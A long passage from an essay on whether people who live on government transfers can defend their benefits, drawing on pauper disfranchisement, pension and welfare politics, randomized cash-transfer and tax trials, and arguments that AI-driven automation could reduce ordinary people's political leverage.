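Residents can also leave. A worker from Formosa can move to Buenos Aires and still vote in national elections. Puerto Rico's population fell by almost 12 percent between 2010 and 2020, largely because people moved to the mainland, where they can vote for president and claim benefits that Congress denies them on the island. Moving protects the people who leave more than those who stay, because the island loses workers and taxpayers. Chechens can also move within Russia, but Kadyrov's forces may follow them. In January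 2022, Chechen police seized Zarema Musaeva, the mother of two of his critics, from her flat in Nizhny Novgorod, more than 1,000 kilometres from Chechnya, and Russian authorities did not return her to Nizhny Novgorod.

The people of a country usually have less protection than the people of a region within one. No higher government can remove their ruler, and international courts depend on states to carry out their judgments. Anyone who wants to leave needs another country to let them in, and may lose their transfers.

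## Benefit cuts and voting in democracies

People who can't leave their country can still vote against a government that cuts their benefits, if the law lets them vote. Britain and many American states once barred people from voting if they received poor relief, the help that parishes and towns gave to the destitute.

### When poor relief cost people the vote

New Hampshire barred "paupers" from voting in 1792. Steinfeld (1989), in *Property and Suffrage in the Early American Republic*, counts fourteen states that had such rules by 1900, and all fourteen still had them in 1934. States usually adopted them while abolishing property requirements for voting, so a labourer who owned nothing could now vote unless he went on relief.

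The English jurist William Blackstone defended property qualifications for voting in 1765 by arguing that very poor people were "esteemed to have no will of their own" and would vote as a rich man told them to, giving him a larger share in elections. When American states gave wage earners the vote, they needed a new reason to exclude paupers, and they found it in the law of poor relief. The highest court in Massachusetts explained in 1833 that a town had to support its paupers but could claim their labour in return. Unlike a wage earner, who could quit, a pauper had to work as the town directed. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court applied this distinction inside the poorhouse in 1877, ruling that former paupers who worked there for wages could vote but those who worked for room and board could not.

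This argument was about what we now call clientelism, and it had some force while people voted in public. It lost much of that force after Britain introduced the secret ballot in 1872 and most American states followed from 1888, but the exclusions remained. Opponents of a wide franchise also feared the opposite, as the historian Alexander Keyssar has pointed out. They thought the poor had too much will of their own and would vote to take other people's property, which a secret ballot would not prevent.

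British governments weakened, before abolishing, the rule that barred people on poor relief from voting. Higginbotham notes in *Poor Relief Disfranchisement* that from 1885 people who received only medical care from the poor-law authorities kept their vote. Under the Old Age Pensions Act of 1908, accepting the new state pension did not disqualify anyone from voting either. A man of 70 could therefore vote if he lived on five shillings a week from the state, which he received as an entitlement, but not if he lived on the same amount in poor relief from the parish.

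The UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Act* (1918) ended the voting ban on people who had received "poor relief or other alms". The next subsection took the vote away from many conscientious objectors until five years after the war, unless they had done work of national importance. Parliament now gave more weight to whether a man had served than to whether he supported himself.

The House of Lords wanted to keep the bar on relief recipients voting in local elections. In the debate recorded in Hansard (1918), the Home Secretary, Sir George Cave, saw some merit in stopping recipients from electing the poor-law guardians, who decided how much relief to pay. However, he thought marking recipients on the electoral register would be more trouble than it was worth, and the House of Commons rejected the Lords' amendment.

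Recipients soon used this vote. As unemployment rose in the 1920s, several poor districts elected guardians who paid generous relief. In 1926 Parliament let the health minister replace elected guardians with his own appointees. He replaced those in West Ham, Chester-le-Street and Bedwellty, and the appointees cut relief. Although recipients could outvote local taxpayers, they could not stop the national government from removing the guardians they had elected.

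American exclusions of paupers lasted longer. In 1966 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Virginia's poll tax and ruled that wealth was unrelated to a person's fitness to vote, which left the pauper clauses with little legal force. Massachusetts removed the word "paupers" from its voting rules in 1972.

### How a programme changes its recipients' politics

Some recipients are much more likely to vote than others. Researchers explain this partly through policy feedback, the idea that a government programme changes how its recipients take part in politics, and that their participation then affects whether the programme survives.

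Older Americans are the best-known example. Campbell (2002) reports in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* that in 1996 people aged 65 and over were 7 percent more likely to vote than those aged 35 to 64, and 27 percent more likely than those under 35. Twelve percent of the oldest group gave money to a campaign, compared with 9 percent of the middle group and 3 percent of the youngest. Older people had less income and schooling than younger adults, but about 12 hours of free time a day, compared with five for people aged 35 to 49.

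Rich people usually take more part in politics than poor people, but Campbell found that poorer pensioners were more likely than richer ones to complain to an official about Social Security, the federal pension. The poorest two-fifths received more than 80 percent of their income from the programme, while the richest fifth received 18 percent, so the poor had far more to lose. Only 235 older people answered the questions on this, and few of them had complained, so the exact pattern is uncertain. Campbell also found that political parties contacted poor pensioners at least as often as rich ones, whereas among younger people they contacted the rich more often.

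In the 1950s, older Americans still voted less than working-age adults, according to *Why President Bush's 2005 Social Security Initiative Failed* (Galston 2007). No mass organisation of older people existed when Social Security began. As the pension grew, it gave older people a common interest and enough money to retire, and groups such as AARP, the largest American lobby for older people, grew too. About half of older Americans belonged to AARP by the time Campbell wrote. Later generations were also healthier and better educated, so the pension probably does not explain all of the rise in older people's political activity.

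Other transfers seem to discourage people from taking part in politics. *Lessons of welfare* (Joe Soss, 1999) compared people on disability insurance with recipients of Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), a cash benefit for poor families. AFDC was a legal entitlement, but in practice caseworkers had wide discretion. They could summon recipients, ask about their private lives and hold up their money. Many recipients decided that complaining was useless or might provoke a caseworker to punish them. Disability recipients dealt with an agency that mostly applied fixed rules and left them alone, and they found that it usually responded to requests. Both groups assumed that the rest of government worked like the office they knew, so AFDC recipients expected little from politics and tended to stay out of it.

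Bruch, Ferree and Soss (2009), in *From Policy to Polity*, tested this idea on 7,529 parents of young children, most of them poor. They compared recipients of Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which replaced AFDC in 1996, with similar parents who did not receive it. TANF recipients had 13 percent lower odds of voting. If half of the other parents voted, about 46 percent of TANF recipients would have.

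The difference in voting between TANF recipients and other parents came entirely from states with strict work requirements, time limits and penalties, where recipients' odds of voting were 22 percent lower. In more lenient states, recipients voted about as much as other parents. Public housing had no clear effect either. Parents whose children attended Head Start, a preschool programme that gives poor parents a part in running local centres, were more likely to join civic groups, though not clearly more likely to vote. Benefits reserved for the poor therefore don't necessarily discourage them from taking part in politics.

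People who claim cash welfare may already have been less interested in politics, or had harder lives that left no time for it. Bruch and colleagues controlled for criminal convictions, drug use and material hardship. Their comparison of strict and lenient states also helps, because everyone in it received the same benefit, but these states differ in other ways. *Electoral Effects of Social Policy* notes that researchers have struggled to separate a programme's effects from existing differences among the people who use it, a problem that randomised studies handle better.

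### Why Congress ended AFDC and spared Social Security

Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) supported about 12 million people in 1996, roughly two-thirds of them children, who cannot vote. After winning control of Congress in 1994, Republicans abolished the programme with ample support from Democrats and President Bill Clinton (Brookings, 2016). The new law gave states fixed grants, required recipients to work, set a five-year limit on federally funded aid and stated that nobody had an individual entitlement to the money.

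Children's charities and Catholic bishops opposed the law, and three senior officials resigned over it. Recipients had no strong national organisation, since the main one had gone bankrupt in 1975. Many white voters also associated AFDC with black mothers and resented it. The opponents did help to save a larger programme, the entitlement to Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor people. Republicans eventually dropped their plan to end it, after Clinton had vetoed two earlier bills. By 2001 the number of people on cash welfare had fallen by more than half, partly because jobs were plentiful in the late 1990s.

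Social Security recipients have defended their payments much better. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed large cuts, and Galston writes that organised opposition defeated them. Congress did vote that summer to abolish the programme's minimum benefit, but within months Reagan asked it to restore the benefit for current recipients with low incomes (Social Security Administration, *Letter to Congressional Leaders*).

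Two years later the pension fund was about to run out of money, and Congress did cut benefits. It delayed an inflation increase by six months and began taxing the pensions of better-off people. It also raised the full retirement age from 65 to 67, but so slowly that nobody over 45 at the time would have to wait longer. Most of the loss fell on young workers, who would not notice it for decades.

In 2005 President George W. Bush proposed letting younger workers put part of their payroll tax into private investment accounts. He promised not to touch the pensions of people who were retired or close to it, but AARP still spent tens of millions of dollars opposing him. The Nation's *Anatomy of a Victory* describes a coalition of more than 200 groups that answered him at every stop of a national speaking tour. Public disapproval of his handling of the issue rose from 48 to 64 percent between his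 State of the Union address and June. Democrats in Congress united against the plan, Republicans were divided, and Republican leaders quietly dropped it.

Bush also made mistakes that would have hurt any proposal. The accounts did not fix the programme's finances, and he did not consult Congress properly before announcing them. According to The Nation, the campaign against him would have failed without money that trade unions helped to raise, so pensioners won with the help of organised workers.

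### The American cuts of 2025

In July 2025 President Trump signed a budget law that cut Medicaid and food aid. The Congressional Budget Office expected federal Medicaid spending to fall by more than $900 billion over ten years, and food aid by about $187 billion. It also expected the law to leave 10 million more people without health insurance by 2034. Adults who gained Medicaid under its expansion in the 2010s must now show 80 hours of work, study or volunteering a month, unless they qualify for an exemption.

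Medicaid covers about 70 million people, and hospitals, state governments and patients' organisations lobbied against cutting it. Police arrested disabled protesters in Congress. Three Republican senators voted against the bill, which passed the Senate only on the vice-president's casting vote. The opposition won a $50 billion fund for rural health care, and Republican leaders gave up some deeper cuts. Although the remaining cuts went ahead, the leaders evidently worried about how voters would react, because they let states wait until January 2027, after the 2026 congressional elections, to impose the work requirement.

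The same law gave many people over 65 an extra $6,000 tax deduction for four years. It did not change Social Security, and Senate rules prohibit such changes in budget bills that need only a simple majority. Pensioners therefore have a procedural protection that Medicaid recipients lack.

Food aid is an entitlement, but Congress has to fund it each year. When Congress failed to agree on a budget, much of the federal government shut down on 1 October 2025, and about 42 million people faced losing their food benefits in November. Social Security payments continued because they do not need a yearly vote.

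States, cities, charities and churches went to court. Judges ordered the administration to use reserve funds. It offered partial payments but asked the Supreme Court to block an order to pay in full. Some states sent out full benefits, while people elsewhere received part of the money or nothing. The shutdown ended on 12 November, and recipients then got the rest of that month's benefits.

Democrats refused to approve a budget unless Republicans extended subsidies for private health insurance. Eight senators who caucus with the Democrats eventually voted to reopen the government without the extension, and some of them mentioned the people who were going without food. The interruption in benefits had put pressure on the recipients' own allies. When people cannot manage without a payment, the side more willing to let it stop can gain leverage.

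### Britain's reversals

Britain's Labour government won a very large majority in July 2024. That month it announced that only the poorest pensioners would still receive the winter fuel payment, an annual grant of £200 to £300 towards heating. About 10 million people lost it. Charities, trade unions and opposition parties campaigned against the cut, but Parliament approved it in September.

In May 2025 Labour lost about two-thirds of the council seats it was defending in England, and many of its politicians blamed the winter fuel cut. Voters had other complaints, including immigration and the cost of living. But in June the government restored the payment to everyone over pension age with an income of up to £35,000, about three-quarters of pensioners in England and Wales. This gave up most of the money the cut was meant to save.

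The government retreated on disability benefits a few weeks later. It had planned to save about £5 billion a year, largely by making it harder to qualify for the personal independence payment, which helps disabled people with extra living costs. Officials forecast that some 800,000 people would receive less or nothing by 2030. Disability organisations lobbied members of Parliament, and more than 120 Labour members, enough to defeat the bill, signed a motion to stop it. Ministers first promised to exempt existing recipients. On 1 July, during the final hours of debate, they dropped the stricter eligibility test for everyone and referred the matter to a review.

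Another part of the bill survived, and from April 2026 most new claimants who are too ill to work receive about half as much extra support as before, while existing claimants keep the old rate. As in the American pension reform of 1983, the losers were mostly future recipients, who didn't yet know they would be affected and weren't organised. A government that wants to reduce a transfer can often avoid a fight with current recipients by cutting it only for new ones and letting the old rate phase out as current recipients die or leave the programme.

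### Where votes and protest won less

Greek pensioners were numerous and voted, but after 2010 their government depended on loans from other European states and the International Monetary Fund. The lenders demanded cuts in public spending, a large share of which went to pensions. Successive governments cut pensions repeatedly, reducing some of the larger ones by more than 40 percent. Pensioners marched, and unions held general strikes.

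In January 2015 Greek voters elected a party that promised to reverse some of the cuts. In July, 61 percent rejected the lenders' terms in a referendum, but the banks were closed, and the government accepted a similar programme about a week later. Greeks could still vote out their government, but its replacement could not pay pensions without money from the lenders, who did not depend on Greek votes.

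Greek pensioners recovered a little more through the courts. Greece's highest administrative court ruled in 2015 that some of the pension cuts were unconstitutional, and in 2020 the government repaid about €1.4 billion to cover eleven months of them. The lenders also let Greece cancel a further cut planned for 2019, once its budget was in surplus. Pensioners did best after their government's finances had improved.

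Russia's elections were already unfair when its government replaced free bus travel, medicines and other benefits with cash in January 2005. The change affected about 40 million people, many of them pensioners, who found that the cash did not cover what they had lost. Thousands blocked roads and demonstrated in cities across the country. President Vladimir Putin's government kept the new system, but it made a planned pension increase larger and brought it forward, and many regions restored free or cheap travel.

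In 2018 Russia's government proposed raising the pension age from 60 to 65 for men and from 55 to 63 for women. Putin's approval rating fell sharply, people protested in many cities, and his party lost several elections for regional governor. He reduced the new age for women to 60 and left the rest of the plan in place. People who had already retired kept their pensions, and he promised them larger increases.

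Two years later Putin put a guarantee of yearly pension increases into the constitution, in the same package of amendments that allowed him to stay in office until 2036. Voters had to accept or reject the whole package, which offered them more secure payments and less political say. The guarantee now depends on courts that Putin controls.

### Why pensioners do well

Borretti's example of the retired generation is fair, because pensioners have kept their payments in several countries where other recipients lost theirs. Pensioners vote more, they are numerous, people think they have earned the money, and younger relatives support them. Some of these advantages depend on other people having jobs.

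Turnout matters because politicians compare groups of voters. Galston reports that Americans over 60 were 17 percent of the voting-age population but 24 percent of voters in presidential elections, about 1.4 times their share of the population. If hardly anyone worked, younger people would have as much free time as pensioners do now and just as much reason to protect their payments, so pensioners' turnout advantage would shrink. But recipients would be nearly the whole electorate, and nobody could outvote them in an honest election unless they were divided.

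Governments have divided recipients fairly easily, by cutting benefits for future claimants but not current ones, or for immigrants but not citizens. Having many recipients also makes a payment expensive. Britain could restore winter fuel payments for a little over £1 billion a year, whereas Greece could not restore its pensions without outside money. In an economy with little work, most of the money for transfers would have to come from the owners of productive assets, and a government that feared losing their investment might be closer to Greece's position than to Britain's.

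Campbell argues that the belief that pensioners have earned their money removes the stigma that makes other recipients reluctant to defend their benefits, and Roosevelt designed the payroll tax with this in mind. The belief could last for a while, since people who lost their jobs in middle age could still point to decades of work. Their grandchildren would have no such record, but they might claim a payment as citizens or as heirs to what earlier generations built. Veterans' families and the owners of inherited property make similar claims today, with some success.

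In a highly automated economy, people who depend on transfers would first lose the political support of working relatives. Galston found that young American adults were about as supportive of Social Security as their parents. Their reasons are selfish as well as generous, since they expect to collect pensions when they are old and might otherwise have to support their parents themselves. The owners of an automated economy could pay for everyone else's income all their lives without ever expecting to need such support themselves.

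## Experiments with people who receive payments or pay taxes

American welfare recipients vote less than other poor parents, but they may have been less interested in politics before they claimed welfare. Researchers can remove this doubt by drawing names at random to decide who receives a payment. Before the payment, the winners and losers differ only by chance, so a later gap in how they vote is very probably an effect of the payment. Comparisons of countries cannot rule out earlier differences in this way, because oil was not assigned to states at random.

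### Water tanks and political favours in Brazil

Politicians in the dry north-east of Brazil often help poor families with water, medicine or treatment, and expect their support in return. For *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (2022), Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues surveyed poor rural people there in 2012, during the region's worst drought in fifty years. That year 21 percent asked a candidate for a private favour. About a third of the requests were for health care and a quarter were for water. Politicians granted roughly half of all requests.

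The researchers wanted to know whether people would ask for less if they were more secure. They worked with a charity that builds concrete tanks, which cost about $1,000 each and store up to 16,000 litres of rain or delivered water. Their sample was 1,308 households without piped drinking water, in 425 clusters of neighbours across 40 municipalities. A lottery assigned tanks to 189 clusters, and local politicians had no part in the choice.

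The tanks reduced the share of people asking politicians for favours by 3 percentage points, or 17 percent. The whole reduction came from people who had talked to a local politician at least once a month before the campaign, whom the researchers considered likely clients. Among them, the share fell by 10.9 points, or 38 percent. Requests for things other than water also fell, and the reduction continued in the year after the election.

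The effect of having a tank was probably at least twice as large as the difference between the groups, because the groups differed only partly in who had one. Building was slow and other programmes gave tanks to some of the control group, so by late 2012 about 68 percent of the treatment households and 20 percent of the control households had a tank.

Brazilians vote in secret, but the authorities publish the results of each electronic voting machine and assign every voter to one. Bobonis and colleagues asked people which machine they used, then compared machines in the same polling place that happened to have different numbers of treated voters. They estimated that the treatment made a person 10.1 percentage points less likely to vote for a mayor seeking re-election. In other words, the mayor lost about a tenth of a vote, out of some 260, for each extra treated voter on a machine. An effect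 that small is hard to detect, so this estimate deserves more caution than the one for requests.

Although the ballot is secret, clients can publicly declare whom they support. Nearly half of the people in the survey had put up a flag, worn a sticker or shown their support at a rally, and more of them did so where less rain had fallen. Declaring support is a risky promise, because politicians can withhold favours from people who backed the losing side. In 2013, people were about ten times more likely to have received a favour from a politician in office than from one out of office. A family with its own water has less reason to promise the mayor its support.

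### Grants in Uganda

Yoweri Museveni has ruled Uganda since 1986, and his party keeps its support partly through public jobs and favours. In 2008 his government offered grants to groups of young people in the poor north who wanted to take up trades such as tailoring and carpentry. Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala (2017), in *Do Anti-Poverty Programs Sway Voters?*, worked with officials to hold a lottery among 535 eligible groups. The 265 winning groups were due an average of $382 per member, roughly a year's income. The money came in one payment, and officials could not take it back. Four years later, the winners worked 17 percent more hours than the losers and earned 38 percent more.

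Sixteen percent of the winners said they had supported the opposition in the 2011 presidential election, compared with 12 percent of the control group. The share who had worked to get the opposition elected rose from 4 to about 7 percent, and turnout did not change. Blattman and colleagues had expected the winners to reward the ruling party. People's stated liking for the parties changed less than their behaviour, which fits the idea that a better income let them act on opinions they already held.

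This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Brazil. The researchers relied on people's own reports of how they voted, and politics was not one of the main outcomes they had planned to study. They also asked many political questions, and some answers will differ between two groups by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall in Museveni's vote was no longer statistically significant. They also had more trouble tracing the control group, and the results change under some assumptions about the people they could not find.

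The published version, *Do anti-poverty programs sway voters?* (Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala 2018), reports only that recipients "slightly increased" their campaigning and voting for the opposition. It lists two possible explanations besides financial independence. Recipients may have credited someone other than the government for the money, or belonging to a group may have drawn them into politics. Neither fits the earlier figures very well, because more than 87 percent of people credited the national government and ruling party, and the losing groups met just as often as the winning ones.

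### Whether recipients reward the government that pays them

Other governments have gained support from their payments. Uruguay's left-wing government paid a monthly benefit to poor households between 2005 and 2007. It scored applicants on their circumstances and paid those on one side of a fixed cut-off, which allows the same kind of comparison as the population thresholds for Brazilian towns. Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2011), in *Government Transfers and Political Support*, found that recipients were 11 to 13 points more likely to prefer the government to its predecessor. The sample was 2,232 families, according to IDP's *How do transfer policies affect support for the Government?*

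Recipients in Uruguay still favoured the government after the payments had stopped, so fear of losing the money cannot explain all of their support. Manacorda and colleagues think voters who know little about politicians use a payment to judge what those politicians are like. On this view, recipients supported the government because they had learned which party was likely to help them, not because they were selling their votes.

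The evidence from Mexico is much less clear. Its Progresa programme paid poor mothers whose children attended school and had health checks. The government randomly chose some villages to join in 1998 and others to join more than a year later, but still before the presidential election of July 2000, which the ruling party lost. *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?* (De La O 2013) compared the early and late villages. Blattman and colleagues summarise the result as 7 percent higher turnout and a 9 percent higher vote share for the ruling party in the early villages. Opposition parties did no worse there, so De La O concluded that the programme had brought out new voters rather than changed people's minds.

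Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera reanalysed the same experiment with corrected data and found no effect on support for the ruling party. In an earlier version of the paper, they pointed out that the rise in turnout came mainly from new registrations, not from people already on the rolls. They also ran a large trial of a Mexican health programme and again found little effect on votes. Every major party had backed the programme, so voters had no obvious reason to thank one of them for it.

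Niño-Zarazúa and Filipovich, in *Campaign externalities, programmatic spending, and voting preferences in rural Mexico*, also found no effect of Progresa in 2000. They found none in 2012 either, but the programme seems to have lost the government votes in the close election of 2006. Galiani, Hajj and colleagues (2016), in *Electoral reciprocity in programmatic redistribution*, studied two experiments with cash payments in Honduras. Small payments before the 2001 election changed neither turnout nor the ruling party's vote share, while larger ones before the 2013 election raised both.

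Across these studies, payments under fixed rules sometimes win votes for the government, but not reliably. Published studies may exaggerate the effect, since journals are less likely to print studies that find no effect. Cuts may matter more to voters than increases. Baumgartner reports in *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers* that Brazilian governments gained little lasting support by expanding benefits but apparently lost votes when people's benefits ended.

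Recipients who vote for a party out of gratitude for a payment give it a reason to continue paying. The Ugandan grants made people freer to oppose the government, which may have given them more political say but also made future payments less secure, since a ruler who pays people and then loses their votes may not pay them again.

### Money, health insurance and turnout

Richer Americans vote more than poorer ones. If money itself caused this, a guaranteed income would make poor people more politically active. OpenResearch, an American non-profit, tested this with one of the largest trials of its kind. It gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. Participants were 21 to 40 years old and lived in Illinois and Texas, with an average household income of about $30,000, according to The 19th (2024).

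Recipients' turnout in official voting records did not change significantly. According to the abstract of *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, the trial can rule out an effect as large as the ordinary gap in turnout between richer and poorer people. Much of that gap must therefore come from other things, such as schooling or family background. Party loyalty, trust in institutions and support for democracy did not change either, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. Recipients became slightly more favourable to their state's governor, who had no role in the payments. The researchers suggest that people in a better mood think better of whoever is in office.

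There was also some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, and even as a fair condition for receiving government help. Receiving unconditional money evidently did not make them advocates for it. Most also kept working. The January 2026 revision of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) estimates that payments of $12,000 a year reduced labour market participation by 4.1 percentage points and recipients' other income by about $1,800 a year.

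This is good evidence that extra money alone does little to make young Americans more or less political, but much weaker evidence about government transfers. Private donors paid for the trial and announced in advance when it would end, so recipients had no programme to defend and no politician to thank or punish. This may be why the policy feedback that researchers see in American pensions did not appear here.

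In 2008 Oregon had room in its Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance, for only some of the roughly 90,000 people who wanted to join, so it held a lottery. The economists Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein matched the lottery list to voting records and found that gaining Medicaid raised turnout in that November's presidential election by about 7 percent. They found no effect in later elections up to 2010. The increase seems to have come from people who registered for the first time. American law requires offices that handle Medicaid applications to offer voter registration, so some winners may have voted because an official handed them a form rather than because insurance changed their view of politics.

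Recipients voted about as often as the control group in the United States and Uganda, and slightly more often in Oregon. These results do not suggest that payments make people politically passive.

### What changes when the state asks for tax

Rentier state theory holds that people demand less from a government that does not tax them. A test of this became possible in 2016, when a provincial government in the Democratic Republic of Congo began its first citywide campaign to collect property tax in Kananga. It randomly assigned the city's 356 neighbourhoods either to door-to-door collection or to a group where owners were supposed to pay at the tax office. Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* reports that door-to-door collection raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1 to 11.6 percent.

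Weigel could not study voting because Congo had postponed its elections indefinitely, according to a World Bank blog post on the trial. Instead, he worked with the government to set up town hall meetings with officials and a box downtown where people could submit evaluations of the government. Taking part cost the average person about a day's household income in travel and lost time. Participation was 5 percentage points (31 percent) higher in the taxed neighbourhoods, and the effect had not faded after an average of eight months.

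Most people the government asked to pay tax did not, and they were as likely to take part as those who paid. Weigel thinks the demand for tax gave them something to bargain with. At the meetings, people mostly asked for better services or a more responsive government in exchange for paying in future. One complained that the government did nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" People who had already paid also attended, so bargaining cannot be the whole explanation. The campaign may have persuaded some of them that the government was competent enough to be worth talking to, and people in taxed neighbourhoods thought more highly of the government.

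A person who lives entirely on transfers cannot use this threat. Even if the government taxed the payment, it could deduct the tax before paying. The trial also measured only what people demanded, not whether officials gave them anything.

*How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler 2012) reports an Indonesian experiment that tested whether paying tax changes people's attitudes even when the government doesn't need the money. Canvassers visited 1,863 people in 93 villages in Blora, a poor district of Java that expected money from a new oil and gas field. One group received 14,000 rupiah (about $1.40) for taking part and handed back 4,000 as a pretend tax. The other group received 10,000 and paid nothing, so both kept the same amount. The canvassers then showed each person a model of the district's budget, emphasising taxes for the first group and oil money and grants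 from the capital for the second.

In Paler (2013), *Keeping the Public Purse*, people who had paid the pretend tax were more willing to monitor the government and act against the politicians in office than those who had paid nothing. However, some participants in both groups also learned how the district spent its money, only about 30 percent of which went directly to programmes and services for citizens. Among these participants, those who had paid nothing cared as much about misused money as those who had paid. According to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, researchers who reran the analysis with Paler's data reproduced seven of the paper's eight claims.

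People who pay no tax may therefore still watch their government closely if they know how it spends its money. This fits the suggestion from Colombia that voters ignore royalties partly because they don't know about them. But being told about a budget once is different from following it for years. Alvarado et al. (2024) ran a survey experiment in Peruvian districts that receive mining fees, and found it easier to change people's sense of owning tax revenue than of owning mining money. Where people knew little about the taxes they paid, they felt less ownership of tax revenue.

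Blora also differs from Kananga in that its pretend tax gave people nothing to withhold. The tax may have made them feel that public money was theirs, but people can care a great deal about how a government spends its oil money and still have no way to influence that spending.

### Secure payments and revocable ones

The effects of these programmes seem to depend on who gave the benefit and whether anyone could take it away.

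| Programme | Who chose recipients | Could they lose it? | Political effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tanks, Brazil | A lottery run by researchers and a charity | Not once a tank was built | Fewer requests for favours, fewer votes for the mayor |
| Business grants, Uganda | Officials, then a lottery | No, the grant was a single payment | Slightly more support for the opposition |
| Monthly benefit, Uruguay | A fixed score | Yes, the programme was temporary | More support for the government |
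| Progresa, Mexico | Fixed rules, with a lottery for early entry | Yes, if a family broke the conditions | Disputed |
| Guaranteed income, United States | A lottery run by a non-profit | Yes, after three years | Almost none |
| Medicaid, Oregon | A lottery run by the state | Yes, if income rose | A brief rise in turnout |

Only the two benefits that nobody could take back made people less loyal to those in power. The favours that Brazilian mayors hand out at their discretion had the opposite effect, because people publicly displayed their loyalty to get them. Programmes with fixed rules fall between these cases. Local officials have little control over who receives the money, so they cannot easily demand support in return, but voters sometimes thank the national government for it.

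None of these experiments randomly varied whether a payment could be taken back, and the programmes also differed in many other ways. For example, Brazil had an established democracy and Uganda did not. The trials therefore do not prove the pattern, but it is plausible because it matches what happened in Formosa and Venezuela, where people feared losing provincial jobs or government food.

The tanks and the grants also made people less dependent on any government, because a tank supplies water whoever is in office and a carpenter can earn money with tools bought with a grant. A basic income that replaced wages would make people more dependent on whoever paid it. It might still free them from a mayor, because a family with a guaranteed payment would not need to ask him for medicine, but they would then depend on the national government. No trial has tested how people behave towards a government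 that provides nearly all their income for life.

### What small trials leave unchanged

Bobonis and colleagues built an average of 14 tanks per municipality, in municipalities that averaged 49,000 people. They welcomed this small scale because politicians were unlikely to notice and change their own behaviour, so the trial could isolate what voters did. For the same reason, the trial cannot predict what mayors would do if every poor family had a tank. They might compete for votes with better public services, or they might trade other favours, such as medical treatment.

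Politicians who trade favours for votes might also try to stop the tanks. The trial's theory came from an economic model by Anderson, Francois and Kotwal, in which such politicians deliberately undermine policies that would help the poor, because secure people would not need their favours. A charity could build a few hundred tanks without provoking this resistance, but a national programme would have to get past the politicians who stood to lose from it.

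The other trials were also small. A typical Ugandan group made up less than 1 percent of the local population, and OpenResearch paid 1,000 people in a country of more than 330 million. The Kananga campaign covered a whole city and came closest to changing what a government needed from its people. It raised property tax's share of the province's revenue to just under 5 percent. But the same provincial government ruled the taxed and untaxed neighbourhoods, so comparing them could not show whether a government that needs tax revenue treats people better.

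All of the people in these trials lived in states that still needed workers and taxpayers, and most of them expected to work. The Ugandan grants made people work more. No trial changed what elites need, so none tested whether recipients could resist a government that did not need their labour or taxes. The trials were also short. Researchers followed people in the Ugandan trial for four years, which is not long enough for people to grow up without ever expecting a job.

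## How far the evidence carries over to an economy run by AI

Nearly all the populations described so far still supplied something elites needed, but AI could end that. Suppose AI systems and robots do nearly all production, administration and security work. A small group owns or controls the machines, a few other people still have jobs, and everyone else lives on transfers. The machines obey their owners or the government, so the elites are still human.

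### How near this is

American workers' share of income is the lowest on record. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) puts it at 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, down from the 60 to 65 percent range where it stayed for decades until early this century. On a different measure, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. If that continues, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which they made up less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

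AI can explain only a small part of the decline in the labour share. Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that the share peaked at 66.2 percent in 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, when AI could do very little office work. Output per hour rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It would have doubled if AI had taken over half of all paid hours without reducing output. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, though he wanted the country to prepare for serious disruption.

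Economists mostly expect modest changes from AI. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, the political scientist Andrew Hall (2026) describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which economists predicted unemployment of around 5 percent, or 6 percent in both 2030 and 2050 if AI advanced rapidly. In the rapid case, their forecasts for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 ranged from about 45 to 65 percent. They disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about whether AI would advance. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned of 10 to 20 percent unemployment within five years.

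Even at the bottom of the economists' range, nearly half of adults would still be working or looking for work, so the full scenario is well outside what most of them expect. But AI is improving quickly, and the economists are forecasting without an earlier case of a technology that could replace most workers.

### The argument that concessions will end

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, that AI will do to ordinary people what oil has done to the citizens of some oil states. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion by a broader route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Their shared argument has four steps:

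1. Elites give people income, services and rights only when they gain by it or would lose by refusing.
2. They have gained by it because they needed people to work, pay tax and fight.
3. AI will do the work, produce the tax revenue and supply the armed force.
4. Elites will then have no reason to concede anything, and the concessions will end.

Drago and Laine apply the first two steps to companies as well as states. A government that taxes wages builds schools, roads and courts because these raise its revenue. A technology firm short of engineers offers them high salaries and free meals. Once AI can do the engineers' work, the firm has no reason to offer either.

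For the third step, Drago and Laine expect governments to live on taxes from AI companies. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia 75 percent. Drago and Laine suggest watching for other countries' budgets to start looking like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in a Brookings Institution paper, also expect taxes on labour to become irrelevant in an economy without work. They think taxes on consumption would replace them at first, and taxes on capital later. People living on transfers would pay consumption taxes with money the state had given them, so a refusal to pay would be a weak threat.

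Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can lose influence over governments and markets without anyone planning it or wanting to harm the public. In their account, people have influence openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because governments and firms cannot function without them. Competition pushes every firm and state to replace people with cheaper machines, which removes the indirect influence. They think this would also weaken the influence people have through voting and buying.

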